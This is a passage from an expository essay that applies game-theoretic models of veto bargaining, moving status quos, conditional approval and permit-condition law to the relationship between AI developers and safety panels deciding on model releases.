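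Buyers with high valuations accept first in this kind of bargaining, so the seller learns from each refusal that the buyer is less keen than it had hoped. Economists call this skimming. Ali and colleagues also construct a skimming equilibrium for veto bargaining. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this one, the developer first proposes a broad release, which only the most permissive panels accept, and then proposes a slightly narrower one after each refusal.

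If a panel at 0.3 loses little by waiting, it has no reason to accept 0.6, or even 0.35, because a better proposal will arrive soon. It accepts once the proposal is very close to 0.3, since it could gain almost nothing by waiting longer. The developer can't protect itself by conceding slowly, because if panels accepted 0.35 only to avoid a long wait for 0.3, the developer would do better to shorten the wait and reach agreement sooner. The panel at 0.3 therefore gets a release at roughly 0.3, and a panel at 0.6 gets one at roughly 0.6, so both have effective command.

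The proof needs two main conditions:

- Both sides are very patient, meaning that one more round costs them next to nothing, and they are equally patient.
- The possible ideal points either extend down to the fallback or all lie at or below 1/2.

The lower end of the range matters because it determines where the developer stops. If the panel might want no release, there is always a stricter panel that the developer could still win over by conceding a bit more. If the developer knows that the panel's ideal point is at least 0.1, it stops at 0.2, which every possible panel would accept. A panel whose ideal point is 0.15 then has to take 0.2, while panels above 0.2 still get what they want. When the range starts above the fallback, the proof also needs the upper limit of 1/2 to rule out leapfrogging, a different opening move by the developer that is described below.

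Ali and colleagues also assume that the panel's losses grow with the square of the distance, that a refusal never ends the bargaining, and that nobody reopens an approved release. If a committee decides by majority, the result applies to the middle member's ideal point, provided the developer learns only whether a proposal passed, not how each member voted.

Primo's panel and this one can both veto proposals indefinitely. A panel whose ideal point is 0.3 gets 0.6 if the developer knows that ideal point. It gets about 0.3, the outcome it most wants, only if the developer has to find its ideal point by trial and error.

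Repeated refusals don't necessarily hurt the developer, either. In Kim and colleagues' example, panels' ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the developer's loss is the squared distance from its own ideal point. The best single offer, 2/3, gives the developer an average loss of about 0.41. If it haggles until each panel gets its ideal point, its average loss is only 0.33, because every release goes ahead. Both sides may therefore prefer a process with repeated refusals to a single vote. But a developer that thinks the panel is probably permissive would rather make one final offer, if it could commit to it.

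### Leapfrogging

A developer can start by proposing a narrow release, because a permissive panel doesn't want one. Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging, and it can reverse the Coase conjecture's result. A seller can't escape the conjecture by starting with a low price, because every buyer would take it.

Suppose the panel's ideal point is either 0.4 (strict) or 0.7 (permissive). A strict panel accepts up to 0.8, and a permissive one would accept a full release (1). The developer wants to get 1 from a permissive panel, but opening with 1 runs into the skimming problem. If permissive panels accepted 1, a refusal would show that the panel was strict, and the developer would drop to 0.8. A permissive panel prefers 0.8 to 1, so it would refuse the first offer and wait.

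The developer can instead open with a release just under 0.4. The strict panel accepts. The permissive panel is 0.3 away from both 0.4 and 1, so it is willing to refuse and wait for the full release. The offer has to be slightly below 0.4 to make up for the delay. If each round takes one per cent off the value of a deal, the offer is 0.396. After a refusal, the developer knows that the panel is permissive and proposes 1 in every later round. The permissive panel gives in because the developer no longer has a reason to lower its proposal to satisfy a strict panel.

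The permissive panel would have done better under skimming, where it gets about 0.8, only 0.1 from its ideal point. The strict panel gains from leapfrogging, since 0.8 would have left it no better off than no release. It gets exactly its ideal point only by coincidence, because the developer bases the opening offer on the permissive panel's preferences. A strict panel with an ideal point of 0.45 would have received the same 0.4.

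Whether the developer prefers to leapfrog depends on what it believes. Getting 0.8 from both panels is worth 0.8 to it. If μ is the chance that the panel is permissive, leapfrogging is worth about 0.4(1 − μ) + μ, which is more than 0.8 when μ exceeds 2/3. In the equilibrium that Ali and colleagues construct, very patient players behave in three different ways in this example:

- If μ is below 2/3, the developer starts high and comes down to 0.8.
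- If μ is between 2/3 and about 0.81, it proposes 0.4 and then 1.
- If μ is higher still, it tries 1 first. The permissive panel sometimes refuses, and the developer then chooses at random between coming down to 0.8 and leapfrogging.

A refusal can therefore mean opposite things, depending on what the developer proposed. Refusing a broad release suggests that the panel is strict and leads to a narrower proposal, while refusing a narrow release suggests that the panel is permissive and leads to a broader one. Cameron and McCarty predicted that proposals become more accommodating after a veto. Ali and colleagues specifically note that leapfrogging can overturn this prediction.

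Leapfrogging also works when the panel's ideal point can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer opens with a token release at or near 0, which only the strictest panels accept, and then lowers its proposals from 1 in small steps to some cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, which is roughly the developer's best choice if it thinks an ideal point near 0.3 is most likely and the odds fall steadily on either side. Panels with ideal points below 0.25 take the token release, since they would never accept 0.5. Every remaining panel prefers 0.5 to no release, so the developer has no reason to go lower.

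| Panel's ideal point | Release if the developer knows it | Release under skimming | Release under leapfrogging with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In this example, leapfrogging takes command away from the stricter panels, but panels above the cut-off keep it. Even the panel at 0.3 does better than it would if the developer knew its ideal point. Ali and colleagues prove that patient developers can do about as well this way as by fixing their whole series of proposals in advance.

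### Norms and the choice between equilibria

Skimming and leapfrogging can both be equilibria for the same panel, developer and beliefs. Ali and colleagues say that which one occurs then depends on norms, by which they mean shared expectations about how the other side will behave.

Suppose everyone expects a refused release to come back slightly narrower, however often the panel refuses. The panel at 0.3 then holds out for 0.3, and the developer keeps narrowing the release because it knows panels hold out. If everyone instead expects a token offer followed by concessions that end at 0.5, the panel at 0.3 accepts 0.5 because it gains nothing by refusing. The developer has a reason to start with the token offer, since any other opening would lead the panel to expect skimming. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, and neither the parties' preferences nor their formal powers favour one over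 the other.

Norms have this role only if the developer is uncertain and can propose more than once, since Primo showed that only one outcome is possible when preferences are known. Norms also matter less if the developer believes that the panel might want no release and that lower ideal points are more likely than higher ones. Kartik and colleagues showed that the developer can then do no better than let each panel have its ideal point. In that case, every equilibrium gives patient developers about the same result as skimming does.

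This suggests that a new AI oversight body's first few refusals could matter more than the releases they concern. If a developer responds to them with narrower proposals, the panel may learn to expect the same response to later refusals. The model does not show how such expectations form, and Ali and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments to find out.

### A developer for whom delay is costly

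A developer can lose revenue, or its lead over a competitor, when a release is delayed, while the panel may lose very little by waiting. The models do not prove that the panel can therefore simply wait until it gets its way. Ali and colleagues assume that both sides are equally patient, and Primo allows unequal patience only where preferences are known. We can therefore only infer the effects of a damaging delay when preferences are uncertain.

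When preferences are known, the developer's losses from delay should make no difference. The developer proposes 0.6 at the start and the panel accepts, so there is no delay. To win more, the panel would have to be willing to lose something by refusing, and the developer's larger losses don't change what the panel would lose.

When the developer is unsure of the panel's preferences, losses from delay can make it more cautious. In Cameron and McCarty's example with a breakdown risk of 0.6, the developer first proposes a full release unless the chance of a strict panel is above 0.625. If the developer also loses the equivalent of 0.2 on the release scale when the panel refuses, that threshold falls to 0.5. So when the chance of a strict panel is between 0.5 and 0.625, a moderate panel gets a release of 0.5 without refusing anything, where it would otherwise have had to accept a full release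 of 1.

But the developer's impatience can also hurt a panel. In the example with panels at 0.4 and 0.7, leapfrogging takes two rounds if the panel is permissive. If waiting for the second round lowers the developer's payoff by 0.2, leapfrogging is worth at most 0.8 to it, and it does at least as well by proposing 0.8 at once. This helps the permissive panel, which would otherwise have ended up with a full release. But only leapfrogging would have given the strict panel its ideal point of 0.4. Without it, that panel has to settle for 0.8, which is no better for it than no release.

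The effect of repeated refusals also depends on whether delay hurts the panel. If each review takes six months and the panel's members come under pressure to let something through, a refusal does both sides a lot of harm and every proposal looks more like a final offer. In Wolitzky's example, the seller opens at 0.33 when each round takes a quarter off the value of a deal, compared with 0.09 when it takes off one per cent. Slow reviews may therefore weaken a panel that can't easily wait, even though they hurt the developer too.

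*Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt, 1992) comes closest to a general result on unequal patience. It considers a player who might be committed to a single course of action. If she is patient enough compared with her opponent, she gets at least what she would have got by committing openly, however small the chance that she really is committed. But this holds only in games of "conflicting interests", where her preferred commitment leaves the opponent with no more than he could have guaranteed himself anyway.

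A panel committed to a release at 0.3 does not clearly fit Schmidt's condition, because the developer still prefers 0.3 to no release. The developer may find it worthwhile to keep testing what the panel's true terms are, since it has something to gain from them. A panel committed to no release at all fits the condition much better, but that panel can already get its way by refusing.

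## What happens when each approval becomes the baseline for the next?

In the models so far, an approval settled the matter and a refusal always led to the same fallback. But a developer that wins approval for one AI model will soon submit a successor, and the decision accepted last time may become the fallback for the new round. The panel will then expect the new model to keep the old one's safeguards, and the developer will expect to keep the access it already has.

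On the release scale, making each approval the new fallback can hurt the panel, because a veto over new releases can't undo an earlier one. If a panel that prefers 0.3 approves 0.6 and later comes to prefer 0.1, it is stuck with 0.6. If the fallback had returned to 0, the panel could have limited the next release to 0.2.

A panel that anticipates this will be stricter from the start. Suppose it knows that its ideal point will be 0.3 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, and it cares equally about both. If it refuses the first release, it is 0.3 from its ideal point now and 0.1 from it later, when it accepts 0.2, for a total distance of 0.4. If it accepts a release at b, with b above 0.3, access stays at b in both periods and the total distance is (b − 0.3) + (b − 0.1). This exceeds 0.4 when b is above 0.4, so the panel now refuses 0.6 and the developer proposes 0.4.

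Proposers may also hold back. In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017) find that a proposer doesn't push policy as far as she could when future proposers and veto players are likely to be on the same side, whether for reform or against it.

### A division game with one veto holder

At the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations, delegates from smaller countries feared that veto power would let its holders impose decisions as well as block them. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, shows how this could happen when each decision stays in force until the next agreement.

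In Nunnari's game, three members divide a fixed sum in each of infinitely many rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. The proposal passes if the veto holder and at least one other member accept it. Otherwise, the previous round's division applies again. Members care only about their own shares, and a unit in the next round is worth δ units now, so a higher δ means more patience. The veto holder can propose as well as block, and on average she makes the proposal in one round out of three.

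Suppose the sum is 100 and δ is 0.75. Vera has the veto and holds 40, Ann holds 60, and Ben holds nothing. If Ann or Ben proposes, Vera refuses anything below 40, so the proposer gives her 40 and keeps 60.

If Vera proposes, she needs only one other vote, and Ben will accept less for his than Ann will. He still demands something because he might make the next proposal and could then take everything Vera doesn't hold, so a larger share for Vera would leave less for him to take. Nunnari calculates that Ben demands δ/(3 − 2δ) times Ann's share, which here is half of 60. Vera therefore gives Ben 30, keeps 70 and leaves Ann with nothing.

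Ann will now accept less than Ben in return for her vote. The next time Vera proposes, she gives Ann 15 and keeps 85, and the time after that she gives Ben 7.5 and keeps 92.5. Between Vera's proposals, Ann and Ben can take the remainder from each other but can't reduce Vera's share. Nunnari calls this a ratchet effect. Vera's share gets arbitrarily close to 100 but never reaches it unless the members care only about the present.

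Once Ann or Ben has nothing, Vera refuses every cut to her share. Before that, she may accept a smaller share so that she can win later votes by offering less. If the division is 40 for Vera, 40 for Ann and 20 for Ben, Ann can propose 30 for Vera, 70 for herself and nothing for Ben, and Vera will accept. In a working-paper version, Nunnari also considered a committee that decides once for all future rounds. In that case, the veto holder never accepts a cut, because she has no later votes to win.

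### Patience and the chance to propose

The drift is slower when members are patient, because Ann and Ben then care more about the rounds when they might propose and demand more for their votes. The table starts with 40 for Vera, 60 for Ann and nothing for Ben.

| δ | Vera's share after her first proposal | Proposals she needs to pass 99 | Rounds this takes on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
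| 0.5 | 85 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 15 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 42 | 138 | 414 |

If Vera proposes less often, she waits longer for each turn and gains less from it, because Ann and Ben are more likely to propose next. With δ at 0.75, she needs about 80 rounds to pass 99 if she proposes one round in ten, compared with 18 if she proposes one in three.

If the veto player never proposes, her share stays at its initial 40, whereas even a very small chance to propose would eventually bring her almost everything. A safety panel that can only say yes or no is like the veto player who never proposes, so a moving fallback does not by itself give it effective command.

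The drift isn't inevitable, even when the veto holder can propose. When δ is above about 0.68, Nunnari finds other equilibria in which all three members keep something. With δ at 0.99, a division of 40, 30 and 30 can last indefinitely. If Ann helped Vera overturn it, the drift would begin, and Ann would need about 116 units to make up for her later losses. Vera can't offer that much because there are only 100 units to divide, so Ann and Ben are both safe. When δ is below 0.6, the only division that can last is the one that gives Vera everything.

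### The laboratory test

Nunnari tested the game on 96 students at the University of California San Diego in 2012 and 2013. In every round, each three-person committee divided 60 tokens, worth two dollars. The first round started from a random division. All three members wrote a proposal, and the computer picked one for the vote. To imitate patience, the experimenter rolled a die after each round to decide whether the game continued, with probability 3/4 in half of the sessions and 1/2 in the others.

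The veto holder's share rose by roughly 2.5 tokens a round in the patient committees and 3.2 in the impatient ones. Once a veto holder had at least 40 of the 60 tokens, the committee moved to a different kind of division only 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

Fairly even divisions, in which everyone had at least 15 tokens, survived 80 per cent of rounds in patient committees and 55 per cent in impatient ones. The drift equilibrium predicts that committees would abandon them at once. The patient students may have been protecting each other, as in the equilibria with lasting shares, or they may have liked fairness. No game ran longer than 13 rounds, so the experiment couldn't show whether even divisions would eventually have collapsed.

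The experiment is a poor test of a body that can only block, because every veto holder in it could also propose, but one result is still relevant. When other members' proposals passed, they raised the veto holder's share by an average of 3.9 tokens in patient committees and 6.8 in impatient ones, although the model predicts no increase. The average proposal from these members, including those that failed, offered her slightly less than she already had. Veto holders seem to have got more than the model predicts by refusing low offers and accepting generous ones.

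### A proposer who works against a moving default

A moving default can also favour the proposer, as it does in Ali and colleagues' model. The agenda setter has a fixed number of rounds in which to make proposals. Each proposal that passes becomes the new default, and only the last default takes effect. The paper illustrates her power with four options, W, X, Y and Z, and three voters who decide by majority.

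| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The default is Z, which all three voters prefer to W. With three rounds, the agenda setter nevertheless gets W. To see why, start from the end:

- With one round left, she would propose Y, because voters 2 and 3 prefer it to Z.
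- With two rounds left, voters know that a refusal leads to Y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X, so she can get X.
- With three rounds left, a refusal leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W, so she can get W.

The voters foresee all of this. She succeeds because she can find a different majority for each step.

Ali and colleagues call a set of options manipulable if, for every option except the agenda setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Given enough rounds, she can get her favourite from every default exactly when this condition holds. Dividing money by majority vote satisfies it, because she can always take from one voter and share the gain with the others. Almost all policy choices with at least three dimensions also satisfy it, if people judge policies by their distance from an ideal point. An agenda setter can therefore gain by bundling separate issues. Choices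 along a single scale usually don't satisfy the condition. A panel whose ideal point is 0.3 and that has accepted a release at 0.6 won't accept anything broader, however often the developer asks.

The result does not hold under an absolute veto, because the veto holder can refuse to leave the default she likes best. The exception is when she and the agenda setter have the same favourite. In the example with four options, a veto for voter 1 keeps Z in place, a veto for voter 2 leads to X, and a veto for voter 3 leads to Y. Each of them would get their first choice, as if in command, but this depends on the starting default. If the default is W, the outcome is W whoever holds the veto, because the agenda setter has no reason to propose anything else.

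The agenda setter can still take whatever the veto doesn't protect. Suppose three voters start with 30 each, she starts with 10, and voters say yes when they are indifferent. Under majority rule, she can get all 100 in three rounds. If every proposal also needs voter 1's consent, she can take the other two voters' shares and end up with 70, while voter 1 keeps 30. Vera would be in voter 1's position if she never made proposals.

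The agenda setter's power also depends on whether there is a deadline. If the rounds never end, she can get only Y from a default of Z. Voters 2 and 3 would refuse to move from Y to X because she would then propose W, and they prefer Y to W. The version without a deadline is probably closer to a long series of AI releases, since developers keep producing new models with no planned last round. The version with a deadline may better fit negotiations over a single launch date.

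### The combined value of proposing and blocking

McCarty (2000), in *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, argues that the two rights interact, so measuring only one can lead to mistaken conclusions. An unsigned student summary, Wikisum's *McCarty*, describes a model in which members divide a dollar and a refusal leads to another round of bargaining. According to the summary, each right usually makes the other more valuable, but a veto helps only those patient enough to use it, and vetoes stop mattering when the right to propose is very unevenly distributed.

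A two-party case shows why. Suppose a developer and a panel must agree on how to divide 100, and neither gets anything until they do. In each round the panel makes the proposal with probability p. Let u be the share it expects before the draw. If the developer proposes, it offers the panel δu, just enough to stop it from waiting. If the panel proposes, it offers the developer δ(100 − u) and keeps the rest. So

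u = p[100 − δ(100 − u)] + (1 − p)δu,

which gives u = 100p. A panel that proposes a quarter of the time expects 25, and one that never proposes expects nothing, although both have the same veto.

With a moving fallback, these two parties would never change a division of the whole 100, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other. Vera could increase her share only because she needed just one of the other two votes and could take from the voter she left out.

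### Safeguards that last and safeguards that lapse

Whether a safety requirement carries over to the next AI model depends largely on its form. A general rule that outsiders must test every model stays in force until somebody changes it. A condition on one model, such as keeping a certain function switched off, ends when the developer replaces that model, unless the panel can insist on it again. Some safeguards may last without any rule. For example, a monitoring system may cost little to keep running once a developer has built it.

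Governments face a similar choice with budgets. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues compare mandatory spending, which continues until lawmakers change it, with discretionary spending, which stops unless they renew it. In their model, the parties value a public good differently, and those values can change over time. Relying on only one kind of spending can waste resources. Expiry dates and programmes that adjust to circumstances can help.

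The AI equivalent of a programme that adjusts would be a safeguard that applies only to models above a stated level of capability. Without such a limit, a safeguard can stay in force after it stops being useful. If removing it requires the panel's consent, the panel can withhold that consent until the developer offers something in return.

Precedents can also make disputes over minor models harder to settle. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) considers parties whose past settlements determine the next status quo. A party with a flexible opponent has a reason to demand everything instead of half, because winning also improves its position in later rounds. A developer might similarly resist a safeguard that is easy to apply to a small model if it expected to have to keep that safeguard on its flagship.

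But a series of different decisions also gives the parties a reason to hold back vetoes. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) shows that if the same proposal is repeated forever, a party that prefers to veto it can't be persuaded to let it pass. If the agenda changes, sufficiently patient parties may let a proposal they dislike pass for the sake of later ones.

Even if safeguards accumulate with each new model, the panel may be no better off. Suppose a new model could cause twice as much harm as the old one, which would stay on sale if the panel rejected the new one. The panel would need safeguards that prevent half of the new model's harm just to be as well off as before.

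Division games also leave out interests the two sides share. Nunnari acknowledges that members' preferences in the model are "purely conflicting", so one member's gain is always another's loss. But a developer can suffer too when its model causes harm. If a monitoring tool costs it 3 and saves it 4 in expected losses, it will install the tool even if nobody holds a veto. An observer thinking of a division game might wrongly count this as a concession to the panel.

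The conflict is real when a safeguard costs the developer more than it saves. Even then, Vera's kind of drift needs a third party who can be made worse off and can't prevent it. This could happen in a standards body that sets rules for several developers, if a proposal needed only the safety panel's consent and one developer's vote. If the panel could also make proposals, it could offer one developer milder terms in return for its vote for stricter rules on a rival, then offer the rival the same kind of deal in the next round.

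## When do conditions for approval amount to a power to propose?

Few safety panels have a formal right to propose a release, but many can do more than approve or reject one. A panel may give reasons for a refusal, announce beforehand what it will approve, approve a plan on conditions, strike out parts of it, or send back a rewritten version. Each of these gives the panel more influence over the plan than the last, and at some point the panel is choosing the plan itself rather than choosing between the developer's plan and the fallback.

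Miller classifies the vetoes of presidents and governors in a similar way. With a simple veto, which the American president has, an executive can only accept or reject a whole bill. An item veto also allows deletions. A constructive veto allows any amendment germane to the bill.

### The step at which the panel begins to choose

Suppose again that the panel wants 0.3, the fallback is 0, and the developer wants 1 and knows what the panel wants. The panel refuses a release at 0.6 and explains that it would approve 0.3. The fallback is still 0, so the developer can come back with 0.59, which the panel prefers to no release, and the panel has gained almost nothing by giving reasons.

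Now suppose the panel approves the release on condition that the developer narrows it to 0.3. The developer may release at 0.3 without asking again. It can still request 0.59, but if the panel says no, the fallback is now the panel's ideal point of 0.3 instead of 0. The panel begins to choose the option here, because its consent authorizes a release that the developer never proposed. The developer could threaten to release nothing unless the panel gives way, but it prefers 0.3 to nothing, so the panel has little reason to believe the threat.

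This panel gets 0.3 at all the higher steps of the ladder. The outcomes differ between these steps when the panel wants more of something than the developer does. Suppose the two sides are also discussing outside testing for a model already on sale, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an agreement there will be no testing. The developer would like 0.2, to reassure customers, and will accept up to 0.4, while the panel wants 0.7.

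| What the panel can do | Release (panel wants 0.3, developer wants 1) | Testing (panel wants 0.7, developer wants 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, with or without reasons | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Strike out parts of the plan | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Set conditions or amend the plan, with the developer free to withdraw it | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Amend the plan with final effect | 0.3 | 0 |

A power to strike things out does not help a panel that wants to add something. But too much power to amend can hurt the panel, as the last row shows. The developer expects the panel to rewrite any testing plan to 0.7. The developer likes that less than no testing, so it proposes nothing, although both sides would have preferred 0.3. Miller calls such situations "ripe for obstruction". If the panel could believably promise to leave a plan of 0.4 alone, it would get that much testing. Giving the developer the right to withdraw an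 amended plan would have the same effect, because the panel would then have to stop at 0.4.

### Amended bills in Latin America

Many Latin American presidents have powers from the upper part of the ladder. According to *Origins of Presidential Conditional Agenda-Setting Power in Latin America*, ten constitutions let the president return a vetoed bill with additions, deletions and substitutions, and five others permit partial vetoes. Congress then holds a final round of voting on a bill the president has partly written.

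How much power this gives the president depends on what Congress can do with the amended text. *Presidential Conditional Agenda Setting in Latin America*, which covers eighteen countries, reports that the president's version sometimes becomes the default automatically, and that overturning it may take a qualified majority. Alemán and Schwartz (2006), in *Presidential Vetoes in Latin American Constitutions*, found that small procedural details have surprisingly large consequences.

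Miller's solutions for vetoes that a legislature can override show why. Suppose a company's management proposes releases, and its board can overrule the safety panel by a two-thirds vote. On a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (full release), management wants 1, and the board member whose vote decides whether the board reaches two thirds has an ideal point of 0.55. If the panel can only refuse, management proposes 1. The deciding member prefers a full release to none, so the board would overrule a refusal and the panel's veto would have no effect.

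If the panel can cut the plan, the board compares the proposed release with the reduced one. If management proposes 1 and the panel cuts it to 0.3, the deciding member of the board prefers 0.3, so the cut stands. Management therefore does best to propose 0.55, because the board would reverse any cut from that level. The power to amend lowers the release from 1 to 0.55, even though the board and its two-thirds rule are the same.

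Miller also points out that an executive who amends a bill has put a new version on the agenda, and that it may be more reasonable to let a simple majority choose between the two versions. Under that rule, if most of the board sided with management, the panel's amendments would only be advice. The word "amend" in a panel's charter is therefore weak evidence of how much power the panel has.

### Bundles

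A single scale hides one use of a partial veto. A proposer can combine something everybody wants with things the blocking body dislikes and demand one answer to the whole package. Fox and Polborn (2022), in *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation*, study this for two parties that divide control of the legislature and the executive. Their model can be turned into an update to an AI product with four possible parts, each worth something different to the two sides:

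| Part of the update | Value to the developer | Value to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Security fix | 1 | 1 |
| First new function | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Second new function | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Monitoring system | −0.2 | 0.8 |

If the panel must accept or reject the whole update, the developer bundles the security fix with both new functions. The panel gains 0.2 overall and accepts, while the developer gains 2.2. With a partial veto, the panel strikes both functions and keeps the fix, which is worth 1 to each side.

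But the partial veto also prevents a trade that would help both sides. Each would gain 0.6 from adding the first function and the monitoring system together, but the developer won't offer the monitoring system because the panel could keep it and delete the function. Fox and Polborn suggest an "alternating" item veto, in which the panel and then the developer take turns deleting items until one side stops. If the panel deleted the function, the developer would delete the monitoring system, so the panel leaves both in, and each side gets 1.6.

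Conditional approval can do the same job if the conditions and the permissions stand or fall together. (Fox and Polborn also mention a good deal of research that found little effect of item vetoes on how much American states spend, so reformers should perhaps not expect too much from partial vetoes in general.)

### What an unenforceable threat can convey

Announced terms do little for the panel if the developer already knows what the panel wants. They can matter when the developer is unsure, even if nothing obliges the panel to stick to them. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) models this as a game in which the veto holder first makes a statement that doesn't directly affect its payoff. The proposer then makes one offer, which the veto holder accepts or refuses.

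Cameron and McCarty explain the model with four possible presidents. The equivalent here is a panel whose ideal point on the release scale is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.45 or 0.8. A panel at 0 refuses every release, panels at 0.25 and 0.45 accept releases up to 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, and a panel at 0.8 accepts any release.

The panel can't convey its exact terms. If the developer believed whatever it heard, it would propose 0.5 to a panel that claimed to be at 0.25 and 0.9 to one that claimed to be at 0.45. A panel at 0.45 would much prefer 0.5, so it would claim to be at 0.25, and the developer therefore shouldn't believe that claim.

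The panel at 0.8 would rather have a full release at 1, which is 0.2 away, than a release at 0.5, which is 0.3 away. So it can honestly say that it has no objection, and the developer proposes a full release. All the other panels threaten to refuse. From a threat, the developer can infer only that the panel is not the one at 0.8.

Even this is useful information. Without any statements, the developer's best proposal is 0.9, which two of the four possible panels would accept. After a threat, only one of the three remaining panels would accept 0.9, while two would accept 0.5, so the developer proposes 0.5. The panel at 0.45 benefits from the threat because it gets a release at 0.5, close to its ideal point, instead of one at 0.9. The panel at 0.25 gains nothing, since it is 0.25 from its ideal point with or without a release at 0.5. The developer also gains on average. The accommodating panel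 loses, because it now gets 1 instead of the 0.9 it would have got without any statements.

Some threats are bluffs. A panel at 0.6 would accept a full release rather than none, but it prefers 0.5 to either, so it too would threaten a veto as long as the developer still answers threats with 0.5. Matthews notes the irony that only the compromise is ever vetoed. In the example, the developer proposes a full release only to a panel that has said it will accept one, but the compromise at 0.5 sometimes goes to the panel at 0, which refuses everything.

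The arrangement can also break down. If a developer answered threats with 0.9, the panel at 0.8 would threaten as well, and the developer would then learn nothing from a threat. Whether panels' announcements are informative therefore depends on how developers respond to them, and an outsider can't treat a stern announcement as evidence of the panel's ideal point.

### Terms that bind the panel

A panel that could commit to vetoing anything that didn't meet its terms would do much better. As Miller showed, the panel at 0.3 would then get exactly 0.3. In the testing example, it could insist on 0.4, twice what the developer would have chosen. It would get the same outcomes if it made the proposals itself. In Miller's words, the executive has "seized the first-mover advantage". The commitment fails if somebody else can overrule the veto. With the deciding board member at 0.55, management would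 ignore the panel's terms and still get 1.

Miller's executive knows which bills are possible, but a safety panel often knows much less about what a developer could have built. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, consider a principal who decides which projects an agent may choose. The principal can check the project the agent picks but doesn't know what else was available.

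The work grew out of a question about mergers, which Armstrong and Vickers set out in a 2008 version. Suppose a firm can always make a merger that raises its profit by 10 and costs consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. Sometimes it could instead make one that raises its profit by 5 and benefits consumers by 4, for a total gain of 9. If a regulator that cares about the total approves every merger with a positive total, the firm will always propose the first, because it is more profitable. If the regulator commits to approving only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm will propose the second when it is available. When it isn't, no merger happens and the gain of 6 is lost. In this example, the strict rule is better on average if the second merger is available more than two thirds of the time.

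A safety panel in the same position might rightly commit to refusing some releases that would do more good than harm, so that it is shown safer ones. It has to commit beforehand, because once it is shown a beneficial release without a safer alternative, it will want to approve. But strictness can backfire when safer designs take work to find. Armstrong and Vickers show that the principal may then want to permit some projects that are bad for him, because otherwise the agent has too little reason to search.

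Here the blocking body writes the list and the proposer chooses from it, the reverse of the menus that Kartik and colleagues study. The two arrangements can look alike from outside, especially if the panel at 0.3 ends up with 0.3 in both. But a developer offers a menu to protect itself against a refusal it can't predict. Kartik and colleagues find that it offers a wider choice the more it dislikes risk and a narrower one the more it expects the panel to agree with it. If the developer learns that the panel is at 0.3, it can replace the menu with a single offer of 0.6, whereas a panel with binding terms still gets 0.3 however much the developer knows.

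### The law on permit conditions

Courts have dealt with the same problem in disputes over building permits. In the US Supreme Court case *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), landowner Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of a 14.9-acre property in Florida, most of it wetland. To make up for the damage, he offered to give up any right to develop the other 11 acres or so. The water district considered this inadequate and said he could either build on one acre and give up development on the remaining 13.9, or build as planned if he also paid for improvements to district-owned wetlands several miles away. The district said it would consider equivalent proposals. Koontz thought the demands were excessive and sued.

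Two earlier cases supplied the test. *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) requires an "essential nexus", meaning that a condition must serve the interest for which the government could have refused the permit. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) adds "rough proportionality" between the condition and the effects of the development. So a town may require a developer to give up land for a wider road if the project will bring heavy traffic.

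The reasoning behind the test resembles the setter model with the roles reversed. Suppose a permit is worth $100,000 to an owner, and the town wants a strip of his land worth $30,000. If the town may attach any condition it likes, he will give up the strip without payment to get the permit, although the Constitution would otherwise entitle him to compensation. The Supreme Court's decision in *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) gives the example of a planning commission that grants a building permit only if it can hold its annual holiday party in the applicant's backyard.

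In Koontz's case, five justices held that the test applies even if the government refuses the permit because the owner won't agree to its demands, and even if it asks for money instead of land. They did not decide whether the district's demands had failed the test. Singh (2013) reported in *Details* that the four dissenters accepted that the test covers refusals but did not accept that it covers demands for money.

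Justice Elena Kagan's dissent also argued that the district had never demanded anything and had only suggested ways to make the application lawful. If every suggestion could lead to a lawsuit, she reasoned, the district's lawyer would tell it to refuse applications and give no advice, even to an applicant who asked for guidance.

The release example supports this serious objection to policing conditions. Suppose a developer overestimates what the panel at 0.3 will accept and proposes 0.8. A panel that fears a lawsuit over conditions refuses, and there is no release. If it could safely set terms, the release would go ahead at 0.3, which both sides prefer to no release. The majority answers that, without such policing, a body could escape every limit by refusing first and stating its terms afterwards. Both points are sound, and a workable rule probably has to distinguish between explaining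 what the law requires and asking for something in return. As Singh noted in *Opinion recap*, the majority did not contest Kagan's account of what the district had done. It left that question to the Florida courts.

### Does the power to refuse include the power to set terms?

An old legal argument holds that an official who may refuse approval outright may also take the milder step of attaching conditions to it. A decision printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1980) relied on a 1922 Supreme Court case about obstructions in navigable waters, according to which the "power to disapprove necessarily includes the lesser power to condition an approval".

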